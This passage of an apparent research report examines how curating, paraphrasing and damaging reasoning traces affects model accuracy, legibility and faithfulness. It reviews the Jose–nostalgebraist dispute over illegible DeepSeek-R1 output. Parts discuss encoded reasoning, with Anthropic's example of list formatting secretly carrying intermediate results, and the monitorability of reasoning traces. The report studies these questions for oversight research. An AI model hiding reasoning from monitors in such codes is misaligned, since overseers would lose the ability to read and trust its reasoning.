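Lin and Jurgens used a statistical model to allow for differences in difficulty, overall model ability and how much training data each language has. Answers were correct more often when the switches used words with the right meaning, and less often when they sounded more natural. An AI model judged both qualities, and its ratings of naturalness agreed only moderately with human ratings (correlation 0.45).

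They also measured how often the language changes from one word to the next. The original pens trace has twenty words, two of them Chinese, and the language changes in four of its nineteen pairs of neighbouring words, or 21%. This measure had no significant relationship with accuracy in the first 7,000 traces. In a later set of more than 80,000, frequent switching was associated with wrong answers, and reasoning mainly in English with correct ones.

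These are correlations, but they fit the blocking experiments, in which accuracy depended mostly on whether the model could use a language it was good at. There is much less evidence that mixing languages itself helps. Translating traces between English and Chinese therefore seems unlikely to cause a large and lasting loss for a model that is strong in both, provided the translations are accurate. The risk is greater for languages the model has had little training in, and for traces with technical terms or shorthand that are hard to translate accurately.

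## Whether models learn as well from rewritten traces

Besides translating traces, developers restyle them, shorten them and tidy up their steps. Several groups have fine-tuned models on traces rewritten in similar ways and compared the models' accuracy. Accuracy fell little when the rewriting changed the wording but kept the steps in order, and much more when it removed most of the steps or broke the connections between them.

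### Training on paraphrases

Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes the experiment closest to readability curation ("scratchpad" means a reasoning trace). Anthropic had the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases. This resembles a cold start, which also fine-tunes a base model on thousands of correct traces.

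Anthropic wanted to find out whether the wording or layout of the traces carried hidden information that the model used, not to make the traces more readable. For example, a model might learn during RL to write a numbered list whenever an intermediate result was even and a bulleted list whenever it was odd, and later use the type of list to recall which it was. A reader would see the list but not realize that its type carried information. Anthropic calls this "encoded reasoning".

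Paraphrasing should break such a code. If the paraphraser turns every list into bullets, or picks a layout at random, the layout no longer depends on the result. A model trained on the paraphrases can't learn the code and has to rely on what the sentences mean. If the model trained on the originals got much of its accuracy from the code, the model trained on the paraphrases should be clearly less accurate.

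Anthropic found that the two models' accuracy was "very close" on 1,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. On a test of that size, a model that answers about 80% correctly has a standard error of about one percentage point, so a very small difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic also trained models to leave the trace empty or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and both kinds of model performed poorly. Counting gives a model many extra tokens to compute with, so the benefit of the real traces must have come mostly from their content. Lanham and colleagues used rows of dots to test whether extra tokens alone help, but without any training.

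A large drop in accuracy would have been harder to interpret, because the base model might have struggled to imitate a style it had rarely seen in its earlier training. To reduce this risk, Anthropic told the paraphraser to use common formatting. It also tried paraphrasing each paragraph while a trained model was still writing, but asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered MATH accuracy by 7% even without paraphrasing. A drop in accuracy after blocking a language is similarly hard to interpret.

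The close result doesn't completely rule out a hidden code. A paraphraser that always swapped bullets for numbers would preserve the code in a new form. Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving the paraphraser rules for standardizing the text and by sampling at a temperature of 1, which adds random variation. If the paraphrases destroyed only a quarter of the hidden information and this lowered accuracy by one point, all of the hidden information might account for about four points, assuming the loss is proportional.

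The quality of the paraphrases made some difference. Anthropic also tried cutting each trace into chunks and paraphrasing them separately, which made the style less consistent. Models trained on the chunked paraphrases did slightly worse than models trained on whole-trace paraphrases. One chunked paraphrase contains the sentence "This doesn't help with X", apparently a stock phrase with its placeholder left in. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic filtered only the whole-trace paraphrases by length, removing the tenth or so that were at least 25% longer or shorter than their originals.

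Deleting 5% of the words at random also reduced one model's accuracy slightly, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. The losses were about the same for original and paraphrased traces. Anthropic considers this ambiguous evidence about hidden codes, because a base model also has trouble imitating badly damaged text.

The main implication for readability curation is that a model can learn mathematics about as well from reworded traces as from the originals. The rewording even changed "I'll start by figuring out" in Claude's trace to "Let's determine", the reverse of DeepSeek's switch from "we" to "I". DeepSeek's switch therefore probably had little effect on accuracy by itself.

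However, the traces that DeepSeek cleaned up were harder to rewrite than Claude's, which were already in clear English. Some of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces mixed two languages. The experiment covers only mathematics, and it doesn't test whether switching languages carries useful information or whether a disorderly trace is as easy to paraphrase accurately as a clear one.

Paraphrasing also can't reveal that a trace's plain meaning is misleading. In the pens example, a professor's remark changed the model's answer to eight dollars, and the trace left the remark out. A good paraphrase would leave it out too, and a model trained on the paraphrase could still learn to multiply four packs by two dollars.

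### Changing the numbers or the order of steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), the team behind Sky-T1, tested much more drastic changes in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

Some of the changes altered the content of the steps but not their sequence. The researchers replaced digits with random ones in one version and removed reasoning keywords such as "wait" and "but" in another. They also trained a model on an equal number of traces that had reached wrong answers. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of mathematics problems.

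| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits replaced | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced | 2.7 |

The published average for the original model is 56.7%, but its four scores (84.8, 16.7, 67.5 and 47.6) average 54.2%. The other published averages match their scores.

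Gaps of three or four points in the table could be partly chance. Removing 50% of the keywords gave a higher score (65.9%) than removing 20% (62.3%). One of the four tests is AIME 2024, where a single extra correct answer raises the four-test average by about 0.8 points.

Even so, the models learned something from traces that ended in wrong answers, which can still contain many sound steps. This suggests that removing such traces may matter less for accuracy than one would expect. Every developer whose rules this report has described removed them where it could check the answers.

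The results for altered digits are more surprising, but they don't show that numbers are unimportant. When the researchers replace 70% of digits at random, the correct digit still appears in a given position about 37% of the time, because 30% of digits stay the same and a random replacement is correct one time in ten. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so the correct digit is still the most common, and a model that already knows arithmetic gets some support for what it knows. When the researchers replace every digit, all ten are equally common and the average falls to 2.7%, presumably because the model has learned to write random numbers.

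Other changes kept the contents of individual steps but disturbed the sequence. The researchers had a Llama model divide each trace into steps, starting a new one at each backtrack, self-check or other change of direction. They shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from traces about other problems, but left the final worked solution unchanged. These are the average accuracies when the change affected a third, two-thirds or all of the steps.

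| Change | 33% of steps | 67% of steps | 100% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 62.3 | 57.2 | 56.1 |
| Deleted | 62.3 | 53.5 | 49.5 |
| Replaced with steps from other traces | 63.7 | 52.0 | 44.5 |

Changing a third of the steps lowered accuracy about as much as removing all the keywords. Changing two-thirds or more eliminated most or all of the benefit of training, and in several cases left the model less accurate than before training.

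Deleting steps also shortens the traces, which could explain some of the loss. But replacing steps was at least as harmful, even though it mostly keeps the length the same. The resulting model wrote long answers full of reasoning keywords but referred to earlier steps that didn't exist. For example, it would write "Case 2" without having written "Case 1". Models trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

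The model had picked up the vocabulary of self-correction from the traces without learning to correct itself. A developer who judges traces by their style could easily miss this kind of failure. The keyword experiment also suggests that the vocabulary is separate from the skill, since removing those words did little harm as long as the steps stayed in place.

The subtitle of Li, Cao and colleagues' preprint, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates their results, since performance collapsed when every digit was random. The peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, drops the subtitle. Its abstract claims only that training on traces with wrong content still brings significant gains, while a broken structure brings smaller gains or even losses.

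The experiment also started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 84.8% on MATH500. Such a model may need little more than a demonstration of how to check and revise its work. A base model weaker in mathematics could depend more on correct numbers in the traces.

The researchers also trained the same model on short worked solutions from the public NuminaMath-CoT dataset instead of QwQ's long traces. Accuracy fell on all four tests, and the average dropped from 54.2% to 43.8%. These solutions go step by step towards the answer, with little of the checking and backtracking that makes QwQ's traces tiring to read. They also differ in length and author, among other things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the checking and backtracking. But it does show that tidy solutions can be poor training material for a model that already does better without them.

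### Summaries, explanations and traces written by a program

DeepSeek cleaned up its traces on the assumption that people would read them. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared how readable people found traces with how well models learned from them.

The questions were much simpler than competition mathematics problems. Each came with a short list of facts about a person and asked about events that overlapped in time. The answer usually depended on only one or two facts. The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on about 3,800 questions and tested them on 950 others.

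They used four main types of trace:

- DeepSeek-R1's own traces, limited to those with correct answers
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, in fewer than 100 words
- explanations by GPT-4o-mini, which saw the trace and the correct answer and had to justify the answer clearly
- traces from a program that picked out the relevant facts

Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for all of the four models except Qwen3-8B. Summaries and explanations worked better than the program's traces, which gave some of the lowest accuracy even though their reasoning was always correct. Models trained on deliberately incorrect traces also did badly.

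The researchers then recruited 100 people in the United States, 25 for each type of trace. Each person read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the results. Higher numbers are better in the first three rows and worse in the last two.

| Statement or question | DeepSeek-R1 | Summaries | Explanations | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
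| No major gaps in the reasoning | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand of the task | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, though values such as 4.54 look more like means. Either way, people rated DeepSeek-R1's traces the least readable and the most frustrating, even though its developers had put considerable effort into making its reasoning readable. The traces were compared with short texts about simple questions, so the ratings don't show that the effort failed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces might have scored even lower for readability.

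Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve accuracy and write separate explanations for users. Their results support a weaker claim, that the most readable of these four types was not the best for training. The types also differ in length and in how much of the original reasoning they keep. A summary of fewer than 100 words omits most of a long trace, and a model trained on such summaries learns to write less before answering. The missing steps or the reduced computation, rather than readability, could explain the lower accuracy.

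Anthropic's experiment largely avoids this problem because its paraphrases were about as long as the originals. The two studies are therefore compatible. A developer can change the wording of a trace without losing much accuracy, but compressing it to make it easier to read is riskier.

According to Bhambri and colleagues, models can perform better after training on traces with incorrect content, as long as the final solutions are correct. They cite *Beyond Semantics* (Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), also from Kambhampati's group, and an earlier study of their own. If this is right, a trace can help a model without describing a valid way to reach the answer.

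That seems to conflict with the results on competition mathematics, where steps from unrelated problems pushed accuracy below its starting point even though the final solutions stayed correct. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that only has to look up one or two facts might find the answer whatever its trace contains, but on a hard mathematics problem it needs to carry intermediate results from one step to the next. Whether irrelevant text is harmful would then depend on how much the model needs the trace, and most developers of reasoning models include many hard problems.

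### How useful traces are to weaker models

A trace can also help a model that reads it without being trained on it. Roytburg and colleagues measure how well a weaker model finishes a problem from the opening of another model's trace. This gives some idea of which traces contain the steps a less capable model needs.

The researchers collected about 84,000 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems all 12 models had answered correctly.

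Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces were the most useful on average, followed by those of Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B and DeepSeek-R1. All three models wrote long traces. Longer traces were generally more useful (correlation 0.68), and the models with the most concise traces ranked in the lower half. Gemma-3-12B's traces averaged 686 tokens, while OpenReasoning-32B's averaged 5,716.

Adjusting for length changed the ranking only moderately (correlation 0.73 with the original), so length does not fully explain it. The ranking also stayed similar when the researchers removed every opening that already contained the answer (average correlation 0.84), so the weak models were not merely copying answers that appeared early in the traces.

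DeepSeek-R1's traces ranked third for usefulness to small models, while people in a separate study rated them the hardest to follow. The questions differed, but repetition and detours could explain both results. They tire human readers, whereas a weaker model may benefit from having every step spelled out. DeepSeek-R1 ranked joint eighth for avoiding redundancy, and Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked eleventh. Removing repetition to help people might make traces less useful to small models.

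The ranking also provides little evidence about the effect of DeepSeek's own curation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ranked tenth, seven places below DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek had fine-tuned both on the same 800,000 examples. The difference must come from something other than those examples, such as the models' size or the final round of RL that only DeepSeek-R1 received.

In mathematics, more useful traces were also easier to check. The researchers inserted errors into correct traces and used Phi-3-Mini to classify each trace as correct or incorrect. When a model's traces ranked higher for usefulness, a larger share of Phi-3-Mini's rejections were justified (correlation 0.90). On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after an adjustment for length, probably because the small model lacked the necessary factual knowledge.

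Filtering traces with a reward model, a network trained to score outputs by quality, doesn't necessarily select the most useful ones. Scores from two such models, and from a third that scores each step, were almost unrelated to the usefulness of individual traces, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.02.

These findings concern reading, and a trace that helps a model finish one problem may not teach it to solve others. Roytburg and colleagues mention training smaller models as a possible application but did not try it. Their results still fit the training experiments, because the short traces that people like to read often leave out steps a model could use.

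### How much DeepSeek's rewriting may have cost

In these experiments, the effect of rewriting a trace depends mainly on how many steps it keeps and whether each step still follows from earlier ones. Paraphrasing keeps nearly all the steps. Summarizing keeps the main results but drops the attempts that led to them. Shuffling keeps every step but may put a check before the calculation it was meant to verify.

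DeepSeek's rewriting of its cold-start traces was probably closer to paraphrase than to summary. The company wanted detailed reasoning that included reflection and verification, which a summary would usually drop. Changes of tone or pronoun and careful translation alter the wording but keep the reasoning steps.

The base model's large gain on AIME after the cold start is some indirect evidence that DeepSeek's rewriting didn't reduce its traces to tidy solutions. In experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, a model trained on traces with all the reasoning steps deleted scored 13.3% on AIME, slightly below the original model's 16.7%, and training on short solutions gave the same 13.3%. But DeepSeek-V3-Base is a much larger model with a different starting point, and the comparison can't show whether the rewriter removed a modest share of the steps.

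There are reasons to suspect that the rewriting removed some content. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were repetitive and hard to read, so a model instructed to refine them had more to cut than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to cut from Claude's clear English. DeepSeek also asked for traces that start by making sense of the problem, which could have led the rewriter to move or invent an opening step. However, the format filter had already removed traces with obvious repetition, so there would have been less to tidy.

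If a rewriter deleted up to a third of the steps, the loss in accuracy might be too small to notice. Li, Cao and colleagues measured 62.3% accuracy after such a deletion, against 66.3% for intact traces, but they chose the deleted steps at random. A rewriter aiming for clarity would tend to remove failed attempts and second thoughts, and the researchers believe that examples of recovering from errors and dead ends are important for learning to reason. Selective deletion could therefore be more harmful than random deletion of the same size, or less harmful if it mostly removed repetition.

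A developer could partly check whether rewriting dropped reasoning steps by counting the attempts, checks and corrections before and after. This would be more informative than comparing lengths, because a rewriter can keep the length the same by expanding some steps and dropping others. Anthropic discarded paraphrases whose length had changed by 25% or more, which would catch heavy compression.

RL might also reduce the difference. Anthropic, Bhambri and colleagues, and Li, Cao and colleagues all tested their models straight after fine-tuning, whereas a cold start is only meant to prepare a model for RL. A model trained on summaries might start checking its work again during RL, since longer reasoning often leads to more correct answers. Or it might never recover the habit if it checks its work too rarely for RL to reinforce it.

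### Why good accuracy is not a sign of faithfulness

A model may learn as well from rewritten traces as from the originals even if the rewriting didn't preserve an accurate record of the reasoning. After the researchers replaced 70% of the digits at random, the traces no longer accurately recorded QwQ's calculations, yet a model trained on them scored only about four points lower than one trained on the originals.

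People's ratings are no better guide. Bhambri and colleagues measured "faithfulness" by asking people about gaps in the reasoning and consistency with the facts. The program's traces scored highest, but no language model had produced them, so they could not record how one had reached its answer. The ratings measured how complete and well supported the text appeared, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

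Anthropic's paraphrases provide a smaller but more realistic example. In one original trace, Claude correctly calculates that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then writes "Actually, hang on" and checks the result. The paraphrase replaces those words with "This is wrong," which turns caution about a correct answer into a false claim that it is incorrect.

The model trained on the paraphrases wrote the same sentence when it worked on the problem. It computed the correct cosine and sine of 330°, then wrote "This is wrong" and gave the false reason that the cosine must be negative in that quadrant. Claude's original trace also contained doubts about correct results, so the paraphrasing may not be the only cause. But a reader could not tell whether the model had detected an error or was repeating a phrase from its training data, and this flaw was not visible in the overall accuracy scores, which matched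 closely.

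## Illegible reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ: a disputed measurement

If DeepSeek's cleanup worked, DeepSeek-R1's traces should be easier to read than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) scored traces from both models and found them almost equally hard to read. In 2026, a rerun of his DeepSeek-R1 experiment through a different hosting company produced hardly any illegible text, and Jose accepted that his evidence did not support some of his claims.

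### Fourteen models and an AI judge

Jose removed the answer choices from GPQA Diamond questions to make them harder, then gave the questions to 14 models. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Jose split each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade each one for illegibility. A chunk graded 1 reads like an ordinary explanation, one graded 3 contains some condensed text, and he considers anything above 5 hard to monitor. On one chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 began with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out". A later chunk, graded 8, contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one".

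DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged 4.59, DeepSeek-R1 4.30, QwQ 3.78, and the distilled models about 3.3. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to normal prose in the final answer. The traces usually started out readable and became less so as they went on, and harder questions produced more illegible text.

DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote this way, although it shares a base model with DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Jose took this as a sign that RL had caused the illegibility. That inference assumes that the models themselves produced the gibberish, which the rerun later called into question.

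### Whether QwQ used the illegible text

Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model reach its answer. He took QwQ traces, cut each one at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, and made the model answer immediately from what was left. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%.

The paper version of the study reports the result as a 53% drop in accuracy. The two figures are compatible if both are relative changes. Leaving aside partly correct answers, suppose QwQ was right about 40% of the time with its full traces. A 53% drop would lower its accuracy to 19%. Wrong answers would then rise from just under 60% to 81%, an increase of about 36%.

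Jose concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model. Other researchers objected that cutting a trace removes everything after the cut, including any readable reasoning. If the sixth chunk is gibberish and the seventh contains the decisive calculation, a cut before the sixth removes both.

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026), a set of experiments on small models, includes an example of this. The model is asked how many weeks of babysitting at $80 a week will pay for an $800 phone after a $240 trade-in. It restates the problem, lapses into code fragments and characters from several scripts, correctly subtracts 240 from 800, writes more gibberish, and then divides 560 by 80. Cutting the trace at the first burst of gibberish would remove the whole calculation, even though the gibberish contributed nothing obvious to it.

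Jose repeated his test with 500-character chunks, in case the larger chunks had mixed useful text with nonsense, and got similar results. With smaller chunks, the test discards less readable text just before the gibberish, but it still discards everything that follows. Smaller chunks may also move the cut earlier, because a short burst of nonsense can push a small chunk over the threshold but would be diluted in a large one.

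QwQ normally finishes its reasoning before answering, so an abrupt cut might also hurt its performance because the situation is unfamiliar, even if the missing text was useless. Caleb Biddulph, who has written about reasoning that models learn but don't need, gave an example in the discussion of Jose's post. A model trained to decide loan applications scored 99.5% with its usual reasoning and 81.3% when made to answer immediately. Biddulph thinks the reasoning contained nothing useful and the model did worse only because it wasn't used to answering without it.

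Jose could have tested for both problems by cutting readable traces at similar points. If wrong answers rose just as much, his result could be explained without the illegible text. He could also have let the model continue reasoning after the cut, but he found that it often wrote at least as much text again.

One critic suggested having another model delete only the nonsensical words. Jose doubted that a model could reliably identify which words mattered. He pointed to traces from OpenAI's o3 in which "watchers" means human overseers, a meaning readers might miss if they hadn't seen other traces. When he asked a Claude model to explain a different passage, he got a reply expressing confusion.

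Fine-tuning on cleaned-up traces, as in Anthropic's paraphrase experiment, would be a better test because the model could get used to the change. A researcher who had worked on such an experiment predicted, with 90% confidence, that removing the illegible content would lower accuracy by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as illegible as o3's, but neither had run the experiment.

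### Better or worse than readable reasoning

Even if QwQ uses its illegible text, a readable trace might work just as well. To test this, Jose sampled 100 answers from QwQ for each question and measured the correlation between the trace's legibility and the answer's correctness. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty, since hard questions tend to produce both illegible traces and wrong answers.

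The average correlation was 0.061, which is close to zero. Correlations were positive for some questions and negative for others, but chance would produce some of that mixture. With 100 answers per question, a correlation typically varies by about 0.1 even when there is no real relationship.

Jose took this as evidence against the idea that QwQ had discovered a more powerful private language, because such a language should have made its illegible traces correct more often. He favoured the explanation that RL reinforces odd words that happened to appear in correct answers, as it can with foreign words. These words might then prompt the model to continue reasoning, even though they don't express any of the reasoning themselves. He also thought that developers could probably train models to write legibly without losing much accuracy.

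*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (Bernick, 2026) describes problems with reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and with using AI judges to detect it. In a comment on Jose's post, Bernick also reports giving complete traces back to QwQ, sampling several answers from each, and comparing their accuracy with the model's usual accuracy on the question. Traces that were more illegible led to more correct answers, but the effect disappeared after adjusting for length. Length alone could produce the correlation, because longer traces contain more reasoning and more opportunities for nonsense.

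### The rerun with another host

Jose accessed DeepSeek-R1 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host open models. The same weights can produce different text on different hosts, because each host chooses the numerical precision, software and other settings. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that a faulty setup had produced the gibberish. The writer had often used DeepSeek-R1 and usually found its traces fluent, but had seen badly configured hosts produce what the post calls "token soup", a jumble of words that look almost randomly chosen.

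Jose's run covered the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions, with three traces each, and OpenRouter sent all the requests to a host called Targon. nostalgebraist ran the same code with a different host, Novita, and kept GPT-4o as the judge. An earlier attempt had also used Microsoft's Azure, but many of those responses had no final answer, apparently because the model reached a length limit.

The table compares the two runs. The figures for Targon come from nostalgebraist's analysis of Jose's data, because some of the percentages in Jose's paper did not match his files.

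| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. With about 300 traces per run, the four-point rise in fully correct answers could be due to chance, but the fall of more than eleven points in incorrect answers probably isn't.

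nostalgebraist also looked at the questions on which Targon's three traces had averaged 7 or more for illegibility. Targon's answers to them were wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Choosing the questions by Targon's worst traces probably exaggerates the gap, because it also selects cases where Targon was unlucky. The overall scores don't have that problem, and they also favour Novita.

Targon's version of DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than Novita's, which suggests that Targon was the host at fault, because a damaged version of the model should also do worse on the questions. Jose had earlier recalled that only the hosts with readable traces used quantized versions, which store the model's weights at lower precision and can lose some quality. But his settings for the DeepSeek-R1 run requested an 8-bit version from Targon, and as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Novita used 8-bit precision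 too. DeepSeek no longer offers DeepSeek-R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host's version with an official one.

Jose's finding that final answers were always legible is harder to explain by a fault at Targon, because a fault that affected all text equally should have damaged the answers as well as the traces. nostalgebraist, however, had seen token soup in both. The fault may have interacted with something specific to long reasoning, but neither researcher has identified what went wrong.

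### What Jose conceded and what he still defends

In his reply to the rerun, Jose called the evidence "pretty convincing" and said that his paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". He wrote that he should have compared the hosts' accuracy instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels.

He still considers some other results interesting, including those suggesting that models make some use of illegible text. He thinks the results for the Qwen models depend less on the host, but says he is not confident. The truncation test used QwQ, so the rerun of DeepSeek-R1 doesn't directly contradict it. But nobody in the exchange reports checking QwQ's host in the same way, and the objections to truncating traces would apply even if the host had worked perfectly.

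Jose also disputed how much the accuracy figures show. nostalgebraist had written that the illegible text from Targon was not helping the model reach the right answer. Jose replied that such text could help compared with no reasoning at all and still be worse than readable reasoning. nostalgebraist agreed and said the claim was only a comparison with readable reasoning. The rerun didn't test whether removing the gibberish from Targon's traces would have made the answers worse.

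### How reliable the judge is

Both runs used the same judge, so its quirks can't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1's average fell from 4.3 to 2.3. Such quirks matter more in comparisons between models that write differently.

Bernick found that illegibility scores were not very consistent between judge models, and suspected that judges mark down Chinese words even when they make sense in context. A judge might, for example, rate the original pens trace poorly because of its two Chinese connectives. That rating could be fair as a measure of readability for someone who reads only English, but the two words would not be evidence that the model's reasoning had become meaningless.

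Judges can also mistake difficult material for bad writing. GPT-4o gave three of the Novita traces a 5, the highest score in that run, citing complex chemical notation, a convoluted naming process and repetitive explanations. These can make a trace hard to follow, but they are very different from nonsense like "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". Jose said he had received similar feedback about his study, though he considered this a smaller problem than the one caused by the host.

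The January 2026 experiments on small models used Grok 4 Fast as the judge and combined even more criteria into one score: use of English, grammar, word choice, ease of understanding and appropriate length. A single score is convenient for tracking a training run, but a fall from 90 to 70 could mean that the model had started to use Chinese, skip words or ramble. A study of readability curation would need to score these problems separately, because filters for language mixing and repetition target different ones.

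### Whether DeepSeek-R1 needed curation to be readable

The rerun suggests that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is mostly readable when the model is hosted properly, but it does not show why. Some researchers argue that RL on final answers makes traces drift away from ordinary language unless developers act to prevent it. If they are right, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is readable because its cold-start data and language-consistency reward worked.

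Others, including nostalgebraist, doubt that drift is the normal outcome. A reward for correct answers leaves a model a lot of freedom in how it writes a trace, so the style may depend mainly on how the model wrote before RL and on training details. If a model starts out writing clear English, training may do little to change that.

The best-known evidence for drift comes from OpenAI's o3, whose traces have included phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". nostalgebraist finds o3's traces far stranger than DeepSeek-R1's on the same kind of question. That is a reason not to treat o3 as typical, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek-R1's traces would have looked like without curation.

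*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open model for programming, provides evidence from a different developer. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes less common early in RL, but it can increase later when some outputs containing it succeed. This shows that RL can reinforce gibberish, but not that it usually does. Jose thinks the case for drift is well supported even without his own paper.

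Critics say the drift argument is hard to test because its supporters count unreadable reasoning as evidence for it but can attribute readable reasoning to undisclosed training measures. In DeepSeek's case, supporters can fairly reply that the company did disclose its measures.

Both sides could be right to credit DeepSeek's cold-start data. If the model's starting style matters most, training it on readable traces before RL is a sensible way to keep it readable. They would still disagree about whether that training is enough. It didn't prevent language mixing, which returned during DeepSeek's RL. DeepSeek has reported nothing comparable about nonsense words.

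Jose's nearly equal scores for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 do not establish that curation made little difference. Changing the host lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by about 2 points, seven times the 0.29-point gap between the two models. The rerun did not include DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so its score of 4.59 may also be too high. That score cannot be fairly compared with DeepSeek-R1's new average of 2.3, because the difference could come entirely from the hosts.

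Even a fair comparison on one reliable host would not separate the effect of the cold start from that of DeepSeek-R1's later training. DeepSeek's own report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were hard to read is better evidence of some readability problem before curation, since it doesn't depend on an outside host. But DeepSeek did not say how many traces were affected, or how many contained nonsense rather than mixed languages and repetition.

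### Trying to produce illegible reasoning

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes attempts in January 2026 to make readable models illegible through RL. The researchers started with distilled DeepSeek models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which had learned from DeepSeek's filtered traces, and trained them on mathematics problems with GRPO.

Raising the sampling temperature during training was the most effective way to produce strange tokens. When models were trained on school mathematics at a temperature of 1.5 with a bonus for varied output, some wrote more and more of these tokens while their accuracy held steady or improved. Lowering the temperature to 1.3 or removing the bonus prevented most or all of this. After longer training on a larger set of problems, a model trained at 1.5 without the bonus still wrote some nonsense when the researchers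 sampled from it at a temperature of 1.

The reasoning needed for the answer nearly always remained readable between the strange tokens. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to ignore the gibberish rather than reason in it. They did not test this by training on cleaned-up traces, which they mention as a more rigorous method.

They also reversed the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty to reward small models, of around 1.5 billion parameters, for departing from their original way of writing. The models often solved the problem normally and then added long runs of repeated symbols, which was an easy way to write differently without getting the answer wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, their output often stayed fully readable despite this reward.

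Limits on length did not produce a useful private shorthand either. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to use about 50 tokens per problem, it mostly stopped calculating. On one question about a race, it twice gave the wrong answer, "The result is 14 meters", without any working.

Requiring more text than a model needs may be riskier. In a comment on these experiments, another researcher describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prediction-market questions. Its traces became shorter during RL, so the researcher added a penalty for straying from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens produced normal traces, 1,000 produced strange ones, and 1,600 produced complete gibberish. The researcher had deleted the logs, so this is an anecdote, but it suggests that a model can pad its reasoning with nonsense to reach a required length when the extra text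 doesn't help.

These experiments give some support to the idea that a readable starting point helps keep a model's reasoning readable under ordinary settings. The reasoning became illegible mainly under pressures that the researchers call somewhat unrealistic. But the models were small, many of the problems were easy, and the training was much shorter than DeepSeek's. Every run also started from a model trained on curated traces, so there was no comparison with a model trained without them.

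Training one copy of a model on raw cold-start traces and another on curated ones would show how much the cleanup reduced accuracy. It could also help settle this question if the later RL had no language reward. Researchers could then count nonsense words, language switches and repetition separately at regular intervals. If both copies became equally hard to read, the curation would have had only a temporary effect. If only the curated copy stayed readable, the starting traces would explain much of the difference.

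## Whether readable traces are faithful traces

On a reliable host, DeepSeek-R1 mostly writes reasoning that people can follow. That reasoning could still poorly describe how the model gets its answers, and the cleanup is an obvious possible cause because DeepSeek began the training with edited traces. One model wrote the original traces and another learned from the edited ones, so the simplest argument for blaming the cleanup fails, because it depends on their being the same model. A better argument is based on what the filters select for, but the evidence for and against it is mostly indirect.

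### Why rewriting alone doesn't make traces unfaithful

The simple argument runs as follows:

1. The source model used the words of its original trace to reach its answer.
2. Rewriting changes those words.
3. The trained model learns to write the new words.
4. Therefore, the trained model's traces misreport its computation.

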